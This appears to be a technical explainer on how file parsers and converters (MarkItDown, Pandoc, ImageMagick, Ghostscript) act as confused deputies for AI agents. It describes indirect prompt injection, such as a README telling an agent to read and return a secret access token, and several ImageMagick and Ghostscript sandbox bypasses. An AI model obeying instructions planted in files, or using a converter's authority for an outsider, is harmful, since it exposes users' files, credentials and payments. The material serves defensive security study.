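# File parsers and conversion tools as routes to higher privileges for coerced AI agents

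## What is a confused deputy, and why can a file converter become one?

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for a party that lacks that authority. The idea comes from operating-system security, and it matters again because of how AI agents handle files. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. When someone gives an agent a PDF, a spreadsheet or a scanned image, another program usually reads the file before the model does. That program may be a parser, which turns the file's bytes into structured data, or a converter, which parses the file and writes it out in another format, such as plain text. Here, "helper" means either one. A helper usually runs with all of the agent's permissions, even though a stranger may have written the file.

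The ingestion path is the chain of software that turns a file into what the model receives. For Office documents, it nearly always includes a text extractor. According to Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, extraction costs roughly a hundredth as much as rendering the pages as images and having a vision model read them. Chat assistants extract text inside undocumented proprietary pipelines, while coding agents write short scripts that call open-source parsing libraries. These libraries must handle complicated formats. The specification behind .docx, .xlsx and .pptx files exceeds 5,000 pages, and each file is a ZIP archive of XML parts that refer to one another. PDF software also varies, and *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) compared 16 stacks for processing PDFs.

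### One invoice, from request to summary

Suppose a bookkeeper uses an agent that can read a mailbox, open a shared folder and fetch web pages. A supplier emails an invoice as a Word document, and the bookkeeper types "summarise this invoice". If everything runs under the bookkeeper's account, as is common, the request goes through these steps.

| Step | Who wrote the data | Whose permissions the running program holds |
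|---|---|---|
| The agent receives the request | The bookkeeper | The bookkeeper's |
| The agent starts the converter and passes it the file's name | The model, on the bookkeeper's request | The bookkeeper's |
| The converter parses the invoice | The supplier, or anyone who altered the file on its way | The bookkeeper's |
| The converter returns the extracted text | The supplier, though the converter decides what to include and in what order | The bookkeeper's |
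| The model reads the request together with the text, and the agent carries out what the model proposes | The bookkeeper and the supplier, in one stream | The bookkeeper's |

The entry in the middle column changes when the converter opens the file, while the right-hand column stays the same throughout. From the third step on, a program with access to the bookkeeper's mail and folders is processing material the supplier wrote, and nothing in the setup records this change.

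*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping two separate maps of such a system. One shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other shows where each piece of content came from and where it may flow. A tool can appear on both maps. For example, an agent needs permission to read an inbox, which then supplies text written by people who have no permissions. The paper's test for any tool call uses both maps to check whether the content that prompted the action is entitled to the authority the action will use. No component in the invoice example makes this check.

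### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The problem got its name from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy called the account "nearly true", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so the compiler wrote them to a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. SYSX also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned that file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let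 the compiler open BILL for writing because it had the license, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy considers and rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write output outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory, and its name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the output code. It could refuse to write to BILL, but then someone would have to revise the compiler each time a new sensitive file appeared. The output code was correct until the compiler received its license, and somebody would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file to notice the problem in advance.

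The access check worked as intended. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to BILL, and it was. The system needed to check whether the user who had supplied the name was allowed to, but it couldn't, because the request reached it as the compiler's own. The compiler, in Hardy's phrase, "serves two masters". It had authority from the user to write the debugging output and authority from the license to write the statistics, but no way to specify which one to use.

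Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let a program "switch hats" by choosing which of its two authorities to use before opening a file. This would have protected the billing file, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection.

Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names one object and grants the right to use it. Under this scheme, the compiler holds a capability to STAT and uses it only for statistics. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability to the file that should receive it. A user with no right to write to BILL has no such capability to give, and the name "BILL" alone doesn't grant access. The compiler doesn't need a list of sensitive files or a rule about directories.

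Hardy was senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind the capability-based operating system KeyKOS, so the paper's remarks about the small size and speed of such systems come from a vendor. The argument about the compiler does not depend on those remarks.

### Ambient authority and least privilege

The Tymshare compiler had ambient authority, meaning permissions that a program can use because of the account it runs under, or in this case a license attached to the program, without being given them for the task. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that its user exercises without selecting it, and compares it to a world where doors have no keys and open by themselves for anyone deemed worthy. Under ordinary Unix file permissions, for example, a program asks to open a file by name without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds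 or fails according to the account.

Most file converters work the same way. One example is MarkItDown, Microsoft's popular tool for turning office files into text for language models. Its documentation, reproduced on TypingMind's *MarkItDown* page, says that the tool reads and fetches "with the privileges of the current process" and that users should sanitise inputs in untrusted environments. In December 2025 a security company reported the behaviour of the version that serves AI agents. According to OX Security's *MCP Security Alert*, Microsoft replied that the tool was "working as designed", because it runs with the privileges of whoever starts it and never raises them.

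That reply is accurate, but the same defense would apply to the compiler in Hardy's story. As Miller and colleagues point out, the compiler was entitled to its access but used it for the wrong purpose. Microsoft's position does settle who has to act. If the converter will open whatever its account can open, the developer who connects it to an agent has to restrict either the account or the requests.

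Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the older principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They held that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Summarising the invoice needs only permission to read one file and return some text, but a converter running under the bookkeeper's account can also reach the shared folder, the saved passwords and the office network.

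Least privilege would have partly helped at Tymshare. A license to write only to STAT, instead of the whole directory, would have protected the billing file. But a user could still have ruined the statistics by naming STAT as the debugging file, and Hardy notes that STAT needed protection too. Narrower permissions limit the damage a confused deputy can do, but preventing the confusion requires the deputy to keep track of whose authority applies to each request.

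Another of the 1975 principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder add that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Tymshare's system arguably checked every access, but in the compiler's case it identified the program making the request when it needed to identify the person behind it. That person is even harder to identify when the program is a converter, because they may have no account on the machine and may only have sent an email.

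In a capability-style design, the calling program opens the invoice and passes the converter the open file. On Unix, this means passing a file descriptor, a reference that Miller and colleagues regard as nearly equivalent to a capability. If the converter can't open anything else by name, it can't follow a reference inside the invoice to another file. Miller and colleagues caution that removing ambient authority makes it possible to build a deputy that nobody can confuse, but that a program can still be confused if it holds many capabilities and tries each one until something works. An agent that has access to a mailbox, a folder and a payment account, and chooses among them partly based on what it has just read, is similar to such a program.

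### Two routes from a file to someone else's authority

A hostile file can act on the helper directly, either by exploiting a programming error or by using a feature that the helper's developers included on purpose. Pandoc, a widely used document converter, supports several input formats in which a document can pull the contents of another file into the output. Pandoc's *A note on security* warns that an untrusted author could use this to view files on the machine, and recommends a sandbox option, which enforces a limit on what the program can reach. The sandbox covers Pandoc's readers and writers but not the separate program that Pandoc may call to produce a PDF, and Pandoc's developers name one such program with a known flaw. The *Threat Model and Security Architecture* for all2md, another converter, treats input files as possibly malicious and lists internal network addresses and local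 files among the possible targets. These attacks don't require a language model. The same file would do the same harm through an ordinary upload form, and the harm is done before the model receives any of the converted text.

The other route goes through the model. Text in the file steers the agent, which then directs the helper. This is prompt injection, in which an AI model follows text in material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. The result is a coerced agent, meaning one steered by instructions from someone with no right to direct it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, describes an attacker who "controls content, not code". *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) gives an example with a coding assistant and an MCP server, which is a program that offers tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol. Text in a project's README file tells the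 agent to have the server read a secret access token and return it "for debugging". The server has permission to read the token, and does so.

Security researchers distinguish direct from indirect prompt injection, and only the indirect kind arrives in files. In direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions to the model, while in indirect injection the instruction comes from outside material such as a web page, an email or a document. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue that an instruction in outside material is not enough to make an attack. An agent asked to follow a recipe, for example, should follow its instruction to bake at 350°F. They count a case as indirect injection when both the instruction came from a source that the system has not authenticated and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.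 They also formally define the confused deputy for agents.

The two-part test works well for the recipe but less well for the invoice. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the invoice, and the document names a bank account. Paying into that account serves the task, so the payment passes the test even if a fraudster has changed the account number. Siu and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a recipe page tells a shopping agent which payment card to use. They call this a violation in their discussion, but their formula for a secure action would allow it. Using a document is hard to distinguish from obeying it when the document is of the kind that people most want agents to process.

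When a coerced agent uses a file converter to gain higher privileges, the agent is the first deputy and the converter is the second. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Hardy's idea of a deputy with two masters to coding agents, whose masters are the person who installed the agent and whatever outside text or tool description the agent retrieved last. The converter has only one master, the agent, and may contain no errors.

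The two routes need different fixes. Updating the parser fixes a flaw that a file exploits directly, but a coerced agent can still misuse the parser's normal functions. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents does not stop a file from taking over the parser. Giving the helper fewer permissions limits the damage on either route. This is the reasoning behind privilege separation, which splits a program so that the part handling untrusted data has few or no permissions. A file can also mislead a model without containing an exploit or an instruction, because the extractor's output differs from what a human reader sees. Li treats this as a separate threat.

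### The kinds of flaw

Five classes of flaw account for most of the published cases. In command injection, a program uses text from an outsider to build a command for another program, and part of that text runs as a command. A famous example is ImageTragick, a group of flaws in the image converter ImageMagick that became public in 2016. In memory corruption, a malformed file causes a parser to read or write outside the memory set aside for it. This happens mainly in programs written in C and C++, which include many parsers. Both can lead to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run commands or code of their choice on a machine.

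Path traversal means using a file name to read or write outside the intended folder. Archive formats are prone to it because they contain file names. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means making a server fetch an address that the requester could not reach directly. A document that links to an image at an internal company address can trigger it. XML external entities let a document define a short name whose value comes from another file or web address. Most modern office formats contain XML, and a parser that looks up such values for an untrusted document may disclose local files or allow SSRF.

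Path traversal, SSRF and external entity attacks are almost exactly Hardy's case, because an outsider supplies a name and the program opens it with its own authority. Memory corruption fits the term "confused deputy" less well, because the attacker runs their own code instead of tricking the parser into misusing its authority. Even then, the attacker is limited to the permissions of the account the parser runs under, unless a second flaw gets around them.

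### Reading a CVE number and a CVSS score

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one publicly disclosed flaw, so that software makers, scanning tools and news articles can all refer to the same thing. It consists of a year and a serial number. The year is when the flaw was catalogued, and the flaw may be much older.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025) is a typical entry. It describes a flaw in an MCP server that converts files to Markdown for agents. The flaw affected every version at the time, and a crafted prompt can lead the server to read arbitrary files on the machine it runs on. The entry doesn't include whether anyone has used the flaw in an attack, or which files the server's account can open in a particular office, which determines how much that office could lose.

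A missing CVE number does not prove that a design is safe. CVE entries are for flaws, and a maker may regard the behaviour as intended, as Microsoft did with MarkItDown. Mellafe Zuvic audited three software kits for building agents and found that, by default, none of them checks the specific values in a tool call against a policy before running it. Mellafe Zuvic claims no CVE for this, because the behaviour is a documented design choice that leaves the checking to the developer.

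The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and scores from 9.0 are "critical". The base score, which advisories usually print, combines how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs an account or some action by a user, and how much secrecy, integrity or availability the victim could lose. The score does not measure how likely an attack is, and two organisations sometimes score the same flaw differently.

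A parser flaw's published severity score can also be wrong for an agent. Scorers often assume that a person must be persuaded to open the file, which lowers the score, so it can be too low for an agent that opens every incoming attachment unprompted. The score can also be too high, because even a critical flaw may do little harm in a converter that has no network connection and can read only the invoice it is converting.

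## How did uploading an image come to run commands on a server?

ImageMagick is a free program that reads, edits and converts images. Websites run it in the background to shrink and crop pictures, and some AI systems use it to prepare images for a model. In 2016, and again in 2026, security researchers showed that one uploaded image could make it read or write files on a server and, in some setups, run commands there. This was possible because of how ImageMagick identifies a file's type and how it handles formats it does not decode itself.

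### Images that contain instructions

ImageMagick has a separate decoder for each format, which its documentation calls a coder. It chooses one based on the file's contents, often just the first few bytes, because most formats begin with a fixed pattern known as magic bytes. Hadrian's *ImageMagick zero-days bypass multiple security policies* (2026) describes a test in which ImageMagick treated files with thirteen different extensions as SVG drawings because of how their contents began. This helps when somebody has misnamed a photo, but it also means that a website can't control which decoder runs by accepting only names ending in .jpg or .png.

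A JPEG is mostly a compressed grid of coloured dots, but other formats that ImageMagick accepts are closer to small programs. An SVG file describes shapes in text and can refer to other images by address. MVG is ImageMagick's own drawing language. MSL, the Magick Scripting Language, lists operations for ImageMagick to carry out, including reading and writing files. PostScript is a full programming language. The owner of a site that accepts "images" probably expects photographs, but unless somebody restricts ImageMagick, the site also accepts these formats, whatever the visitor names the files.

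ImageMagick decodes some formats by calling an outside program, known as a delegate. The best known is Ghostscript, which handles PostScript and PDF. CERT/CC's *ImageMagick does not properly validate input before processing images using a delegate* (2016) explains the mechanism. (CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws.) A configuration file holds a command template for each delegate, with blanks for details such as the name of the input file. ImageMagick fills in the blanks and passes the resulting line to the operating system's command shell. The shell can't distinguish text from the template from text supplied by the image, so if a value taken from the image contains characters that have a special meaning to the shell, part of that value can run as a command.

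As in the invoice example, every program in the chain usually has the same permissions, because the delegate runs under the same account as ImageMagick, which is usually the website's own.

### ImageTragick

The discovery began when a researcher using the name Stewie sent Mail.Ru, a Russian internet company, a report showing that MVG files could be used to read files inside one of its services. The company fixed the problem that evening. Nikolay Ermishkin, a security analyst at Mail.Ru, found the method interesting and spent several more evenings on it. According to SC Magazine's *Attackers already pouncing on newly discovered ImageTragick vulnerability*, he found some minor flaws and then one that allowed remote code execution.

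That flaw, CVE-2016-3714, was command injection through the delegate templates. Launchpad's *CVE 2016-3714* lists eight affected decoders, including those for MVG, MSL and HTTPS. CVE-2016-3715 to CVE-2016-3718 cover deleting files, moving files, reading files and server-side request forgery. The command injection was a programming error, because ImageMagick did not filter what it put into the template. The other four flaws came mostly from intended features. Synacktiv's *Playing with ImageTragick like it's 2016* describes the 2016 set as a mixture of command injections and features that allow file access. Better filtering fixes command injection, but it doesn't stop attackers from writing files with a scripting language that has that ability by design.

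Ryan Huber, a security engineer, announced the flaws, which others had found, on a public mailing list on 3 May 2016. In *ImageMagick Is On Fire*, Huber (2016) wrote that the available patches appeared incomplete and that everyone involved would have preferred to wait. They went ahead because people other than the finders already had working attacks, and ImageMagick's developers had posted about the problem on their forum a few hours earlier. Huber withheld the exploit but called it trivial and expected copies to circulate within hours. By the next day CERT/CC was directing users to the corrected versions, 6.9.3-10 and 7.0.1-1.

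Attackers moved about as fast as Huber expected. The web security company Cloudflare started watching for malicious files within 12 hours of the disclosure and immediately saw attacks. Most were tests, which the attackers could follow with more harmful attacks. Another security company, Sucuri, saw attackers concentrate on forums, where anyone can register and upload a profile picture. Some of the files they uploaded opened a remote command line on the server.

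Huber recommended checking that each file starts with the magic bytes of a format the site supports before passing it to ImageMagick, and disabling the dangerous decoders in policy.xml, ImageMagick's security policy file. He preferred that sites do both. Huber said that both defences worked against every sample seen so far but could not promise that they would stop all attacks. Ermishkin advised assuming that such flaws would recur and processing users' files in a sandbox.

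Some systems never received a fix. In *ImageTragick* (2016), Red Hat marked version 5 of its Linux system "Will Not Fix" and told users to rename the files containing three of the decoders so that ImageMagick couldn't load them. Even Facebook still had a vulnerable copy five months after the corrected releases. In January 2017 the researcher Andrey Leonov described using ImageTragick to run commands on a Facebook server in October 2016, and Facebook paid a $40,000 reward.

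A few months later, Yahoo had a different kind of problem. The researcher Chris Evans found that one ImageMagick decoder could return leftover server memory as part of a converted picture, and at Yahoo Mail that memory could hold pieces of other people's image attachments. OpenNET's *Атаки на приложения, использующие ImageMagick в конфигурации по умолчанию* (2026), a Russian report on the latest flaws, links to the Yahoo Mail case as an earlier example. Yahoo stopped using ImageMagick in 2017. A site that handles only a few photo formats can often do the same, because smaller libraries exist for each of them.

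### What a policy file can block

A policy file can forbid a decoder, a delegate, an image filter or a file path, and it can limit a conversion's memory, time and image size. When two rules conflict, the last matching rule applies. In May 2016 the file had no rule for delegates themselves, so an administrator had to block each format that led to one by name. Shortly after ImageTragick, ImageMagick's developers added a way to switch off all delegates at once, in versions 7.0.1-8 and 6.9.4-6.

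Most published advice listed formats to block, and the lists changed as researchers found new attacks. In August 2018, a user on a mailing list for Gentoo, a Linux distribution, asked about a new default policy that blocked four more formats. Someone replied that ImageMagick starts Ghostscript for all four and that Ghostscript has many security holes. The rules OpenNET published in November 2026 are several times longer.

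| Date | Where the advice appeared | Formats to forbid |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Huber | 4, including MVG, MSL and web addresses |
| 2016 | Red Hat | 9: Huber's four, three more kinds of network address, and two that put text into images |
| August 2018 | Gentoo's default policy | 4: PostScript, its variant EPS, PDF and XPS |
| November 2026 | OpenNET | 20: MSL and 19 names for PostScript, PDF and related formats |

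Somebody has to revise such a list each time another format turns out to reach the same delegate. Hardy rejected a ban on particular files at Tymshare because it had the same weakness. An attacker has to find only one format missing from the list, so whoever writes the list has to know every format ImageMagick supports.

Small mistakes in the policy file also matter. *ImageMagick Security Policy Evaluator* (2023), by the security company Doyensec, shows a policy that was meant to block 14 formats but blocked none, with no warning to the administrator, because its author wrote the names in lower case and ImageMagick expected capitals. ImageMagick's developers fixed this in version 7.1.1-16, but long-lived servers often run older versions. Doyensec recommends forbidding every delegate and decoder, then permitting only the few formats the site needs, such as GIF, JPEG, PNG and WebP, so that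 formats nobody thought of stay blocked.

ImageMagick's *Security Policy* describes four ready-made policies that now come with the software. "Open" is the default. "Limited" turns off hazardous decoders such as SVG. "Secure" adds strict limits on resources and on where ImageMagick may read and write. "Websafe" permits only GIF, JPEG and PNG. The same page has a long example of a hardened policy for public websites, which disables all external delegates but otherwise restricts only the formats it names. According to its comments, the example does not limit ImageMagick to a list of permitted formats. An administrator who copies it therefore gets weaker protection than "websafe" offers.

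ImageMagick itself enforces the policy, so an error in the enforcement can cancel a correct rule. Researchers found at least three such errors in 2026:

- In February, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25965* (2026) described path traversal past a rule that forbids a folder. ImageMagick compared the rule with the path as the requester had written it, before the operating system worked out which file the path led to. ImageMagick's documentation now specifies that the program checks the fully resolved path.
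- The "secure" policy was supposed to stop ImageMagick from using the standard channels through which programs pass data to one another. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-25966* explains that a second way of naming those channels was missing from the rule. JuliaLang's *ImageMagick's Security Policy Bypass through config/policy-secure.xml via "fd handler* gives the corrected versions as 7.1.2-15 and 6.9.13-40, and administrators with their own copy of the policy had to add the new rule by hand.
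- In July, GitLab's *GHSA-v3j6-27vc-7pw2* (2026) reported that a missing check in one encoder and in the delegates let ImageMagick write to a forbidden path.

### An AI tool tests the policies

In early 2026, the security company Octagon Networks tested the policies with pwn.ai, an AI tool that looks for ways into a system. heise online's *AI finds critical ImageMagick vulnerabilities in default configurations* describes the target as a small web application that mainly processed invoices. Its upload field passed files to ImageMagick on Ubuntu 22.04, a widely used Linux system, with all known flaws patched. The tool identified ImageMagick as the most likely way in, then installed a copy in its own sandbox to study it.

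Uploaded images got past several ImageMagick security policies. An uploaded drawing could refer to a private file on the server, and the text of that file then appeared in the converted picture. Ubuntu's default policy blocked PostScript and EPS but not closely related formats that are also handled by the Ghostscript delegate. The "limited" policy blocked PostScript but allowed PDF, which also goes to Ghostscript. Another PostScript variant was missing from every policy's list. The "secure" policy worked better, but not on systems such as Amazon Linux, where Ghostscript is a library inside ImageMagick's own process. The policy's rule against delegates only stops ImageMagick from starting an outside program, which it doesn't need to do on those systems to run Ghostscript.

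ImageMagick's maintainers responded to the first report by adjusting the policy and explaining that the defaults are only a baseline for administrators to adapt. The tool then found ways around the adjusted policy. Octagon replied that people actually run the defaults, and named Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, Amazon Linux and most Docker images. WordPress, the most common software for building websites, sets no ImageMagick policy and relies on the server's. Both sides have a point. No single policy suits both a print shop and a public forum, but almost nobody edits the template, so it serves as the policy in practice. Practice also varies more than Octagon's list suggests, since openSUSE's *File ImageMagick-SUSE-security-policy.xml of Package ImageMagick.42997* contains a policy based on the "secure" template.

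How far an attacker could get is less clear than the headlines implied. heise online reported remote code execution and repeated Octagon's estimate of millions of vulnerable servers. Hadrian, another security company, reproduced the work in April 2026 and confirmed that an attacker could use a picture to read files and write to /tmp, the shared folder for temporary files. Whether the attacker could then run commands depends on what the application keeps in that folder. Hadrian also used an original build of Ghostscript 9.55.0. Ubuntu's package of that version has had thirteen rounds of security patches that block the writes to /tmp, so Octagon's estimate is probably too high for the full attack. The file reading is a separate problem because it uses one of ImageMagick's internal decoders and doesn't need Ghostscript. A server's readable files often include passwords and access keys, so reading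 them can be enough for a break-in.

In version 6.9.13-34, ImageMagick's developers fixed the variant that was missing from every list, but they issued no CVE number and did not label the change as a security fix. Ubuntu 22.04 stays on the older 6.9.11-60, as is normal for a long-term release, and its maintainers backport individual security fixes, which means copying them into the old version. Backporting depends on somebody noticing that a change concerns security, and nobody backported this one. An administrator who had installed every update and checked every CVE entry would still have had the flaw, on a system with standard support until April 2027.

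A missed backport also played a part in a break-in at OpenAI. On 25 July 2026 three researchers at the security company Hacktron exploited memory corruption in libheif, a library that ImageMagick uses to decode a photo format common on phones. The flaw had a fix, but Debian, another Linux distribution, had not backported it. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) explains that they began by uploading an image to OpenAI's community forum. They combined this exploit with a flaw in OpenAI's sign-on system to enter employees' ChatGPT accounts. To prove they had access without reading anything sensitive, they had an employee's Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, propose a change in the company's internal code repository. Forbidding scripts and PostScript would not have stopped the first step, because the flaw was in a decoder for ordinary photos. Permitting only GIF, JPEG and PNG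 files would have stopped it, but the forum would then have rejected many phone photos.

The account that runs the converter matters as much as the flaw. Antipov (2026) reported three days later, in *От загрузки SVG до root за секунды*, that a one-pixel SVG file had given full control of Microsoft servers in a case involving Bing and ImageMagick. The attack reached root, the account with unlimited permissions on a Unix machine, although making thumbnails does not require those permissions.

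### ImageTragick2

CERT/CC published a new note, VU#580079, on 12 November 2026 and named the problem ImageTragick2. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, had reported it. JVN (2026), Japan's official site for software flaws, gives the note's title as "Arbitrary file read/write vulnerability in ImageMagick-based applications with default configuration". According to that title, the problem lies in the applications that use ImageMagick and the default settings they leave unchanged.

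日本時事新聞's *画像処理のImageMagickを使うサービスに欠陥 細工画像でサーバーのファイル読み書き* (2026), a Japanese news report, details the CERT/CC note, which describes two attacks. In one, an SVG drawing links to another resource and labels it as an MSL script. ImageMagick runs the script, which can write data wherever the account running ImageMagick is allowed to. In the other, a file with a name such as .png has contents that look like PostScript, so ImageMagick passes it to Ghostscript. Ghostscript starts with its safety restrictions on, but in the configuration that CERT/CC tested it could still read and write in /tmp, where some applications keep uploads and the records of who is logged in. *Upload2Shell* (2026) describes a separate flaw that let a document escape those restrictions entirely. Either attack in the CERT/CC note needs only one uploaded image, or a web address from which the server fetches one. CERT/CC warned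 that access to files could in some cases lead to control of the whole server.

The note names Ruby on Rails, WordPress, MediaWiki, ownCloud Classic and Redmine as software that uses ImageMagick. It also covers AI systems that use ImageMagick to prepare input images or convert generated ones. CERT/CC adds that damage can spread further where containers share writable storage, credentials or the data that a model produces. A product could be named without being vulnerable. By 12 November, the company behind ownCloud Classic had confirmed that the product was affected and had seen no sign of attacks, while MediaWiki was listed as unaffected. WordPress, Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat had made no statement to CERT/CC.

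Ruby on Rails, a web application framework, had already responded on 4 November. Its developers rated the Rails flaw, CVE-2026-126082, at 9.8 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Critical Rails Flaw Lets Attackers Write Server Files via Crafted ImageMagick Uploads* (2026) places it in Active Storage, the component that handles uploads. Active Storage restricted none of ImageMagick's formats and analysed each file as soon as a user attached it. VPNLab.io's *Critical Rails flaw* (2026) quotes the advisory: "Attaching the upload is sufficient". If the application stored uploads on its own disk, an attacker could also read any file the application could, often including the secret key from which Rails derives its encryption keys. The flaw affected only applications that processed images with ImageMagick, accepted files from untrusted users and had not blocked the relevant formats. The policies that Debian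 and Ubuntu supply do not block them. The corrected versions, 8.1.4.1 and 8.0.5.2, include a policy file that disables MSL, every format that ImageMagick passes to Ghostscript, and formats that read other files or fetch outside resources.

CERT/CC recommends starting with a policy that permits only the formats and operations an application needs and disables MSL, MVG, PostScript, EPS and PDF. Administrators should check which policy is in force and test that ImageMagick rejects a forbidden format, because the supplied safe templates may not suit every installation. CERT/CC also advises identifying files by their contents, watching the logs for policy violations and unexpected outside programs, and processing untrusted images in a separate environment with few permissions. Updating ImageMagick without changing the settings may leave a server exposed.

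### What changed between 2016 and 2026

The design changed little. ImageMagick still chooses a decoder by content, MSL can still write files, and the default policy is still open. The developers defend this in their documentation, which calls the program "intentionally open by default" and suited to sandboxed environments such as isolated containers, and advises stricter policies for applications that handle more untrusted input. According to CERT/CC, the developers treat any behaviour a policy could have blocked as a configuration issue rather than a vulnerability in ImageMagick. Microsoft took much the same position on MarkItDown.

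ImageMagick 6.9.3-10 properly fixed the command injection flaw behind the original ImageTragick in 2016, although Synacktiv mentions another shell injection, involving PDF files, that became public in late 2020. The attacks in the 2026 note depend on features, and no version number marks when a feature becomes safe. Each application's developers therefore have to decide what its converter may do. The Rails developers took on that job only after a researcher showed what happened when they left it to others.

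Lists of forbidden formats were always incomplete, but the gaps have also become easier to find, so the lists don't last as long. Ermishkin needed several evenings after work. Ten years later, an AI tool worked through the default policy, the recommended one and the maintainers' correction. Other researchers were covering the same ground. In May, Positive Technologies' *ImageMagick and Ghostscript* (2026) pointed to a separate write-up of an attack that used an SVG upload to run commands, and a second team independently found CERT/CC's PostScript attack and reported it to WordPress. According to OpenNET, ImageMagick's developers fixed about a hundred vulnerabilities in the two months before the November note.

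Many more programs now call ImageMagick without a person choosing to. A coding agent asked to resize a folder of pictures may run whatever copy is on the machine, under the user's account and with the default policy. OpenNET lists AI tools that call ImageMagick for such tasks as affected, and CERT/CC asks their developers to apply the same controls as a public website.

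## Why has Ghostscript's built-in sandbox failed repeatedly?

ImageMagick delegates PostScript and PDF files to Ghostscript, which many print systems, webmail programs and document viewers also use. Ghostscript's developer, Artifex Software, built in a sandbox named SAFER to keep documents away from the server's files and commands. Attackers or researchers got past it in 2017, 2018, 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2026. SAFER runs in the same process as the document's code, so a mistake in its checks or in an unrelated part of Ghostscript can defeat it.

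### Rendering a page means running a program

Adobe introduced PostScript in the 1980s to tell printers what to draw. A PostScript file is a program, with variables, loops and conditions. The language also has commands for reading, writing and managing files, as Liddell (2019) points out in *Security Hardening Ghostscript*, Artifex's account of its own repairs. Attacks were almost unknown when Adobe designed PostScript, so the language has no means of limiting access to the file system.

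According to Ghostscript's manual, *Using*, if a user wants only page 5 of a PostScript file, Ghostscript still has to execute the earlier pages, while in a PDF it can go straight to page 5. The manual also describes an option for PostScript files that are meant to calculate something rather than produce a picture.

Rendering a stranger's PostScript file therefore means running the stranger's program under whatever account does the rendering. Liddell remarks that most people would not run a shell script from an unknown source but will happily open a PostScript file from one. PDF left out most of the programming features, but a .pdf extension is no protection because Ghostscript identifies the format from the file's contents. If the supplier in the invoice example sent a PostScript program with that extension, and the bookkeeper's converter used Ghostscript, the program would start with the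 bookkeeper's permissions, and only SAFER could keep it from reaching the shared folder.

### What SAFER checks

SAFER keeps separate lists of the files a document may read, write, and delete or rename. An administrator can add to these lists when starting Ghostscript. Paths are matched literally, so a rule with a file's full path does not cover a request that uses a relative path, and matching is case-sensitive even on Windows. With SAFER off, a PostScript program can do anything to a file that the operating system allows the account running Ghostscript to do.

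SAFER's checks run in Ghostscript's own code, when it asks the operating system to open a file. The manual warns that the developers can't vouch for code from other projects, which may open files some other way. The interpreter, font loader, printer drivers and SAFER's lists all share one process and its memory. The operating system still allows that process to do anything its account is permitted to do, so SAFER protects the server only while the rest of Ghostscript works correctly.

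### The reports of 2018

GCVE's *CVE-2017-8291* (2017), an entry in a public database of security flaws, describes how a malicious EPS file could bypass SAFER and run commands because Ghostscript mistook one type of data for another. Attackers were already using this flaw in April 2017, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists it as exploited.

In August 2018 Tavis Ormandy, a researcher on Google's Project Zero team, reported a batch of Ghostscript flaws on a security mailing list. *More Ghostscript Issues* (Ormandy, 2018) lists access checks that stopped working after an error, file restrictions that failed, memory corruption, and missing type checks in several commands and in the type checker itself. The flaws were so varied that Artifex could not fix them all with a single correction.

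Ormandy also passed on a colleague's observation that the file manager on a common Linux desktop used Ghostscript to draw previews, so a hostile file could run code before anyone opened it.

CERT/CC's *Ghostscript contains multiple -dSAFER sandbox bypass vulnerabilities* (2018) warned that exploit code was already public. It told administrators to disable PostScript, EPS, PDF and XPS in ImageMagick's policy file, but noted that this blocked only attacks that went through ImageMagick. It said the most effective protection was to remove Ghostscript until a fixed version came out.

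Neither piece of advice was easy to follow. Bob Friesenhahn, who maintains the ImageMagick offshoot GraphicsMagick, noted in the same discussion that CERT/CC's sample policy seemed to miss two other names under which ImageMagick accepts PostScript (Friesenhahn, 2018). CERT/CC's note now includes both. Friesenhahn also suggested uninstalling Ghostscript as the foolproof solution, but warned that programs that load it as a library might then not start. Ormandy wanted every use of Ghostscript on untrusted files disabled.

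Three days after Ormandy's reports, Artifex announced that it had fixed everything. Fenn (2018), in *Ghostscript security vulnerabilities resolved*, said that the fixes would be in the next release, in late September, and that researchers should give developers a chance to repair flaws before publishing them. Ormandy replied that the list of patches was incomplete and that a problem is not resolved until there is a release people can install (quoted in Metzger, 2018). According to CERT/CC, version 9.24 addressed the issue.

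### The redesign of 2019

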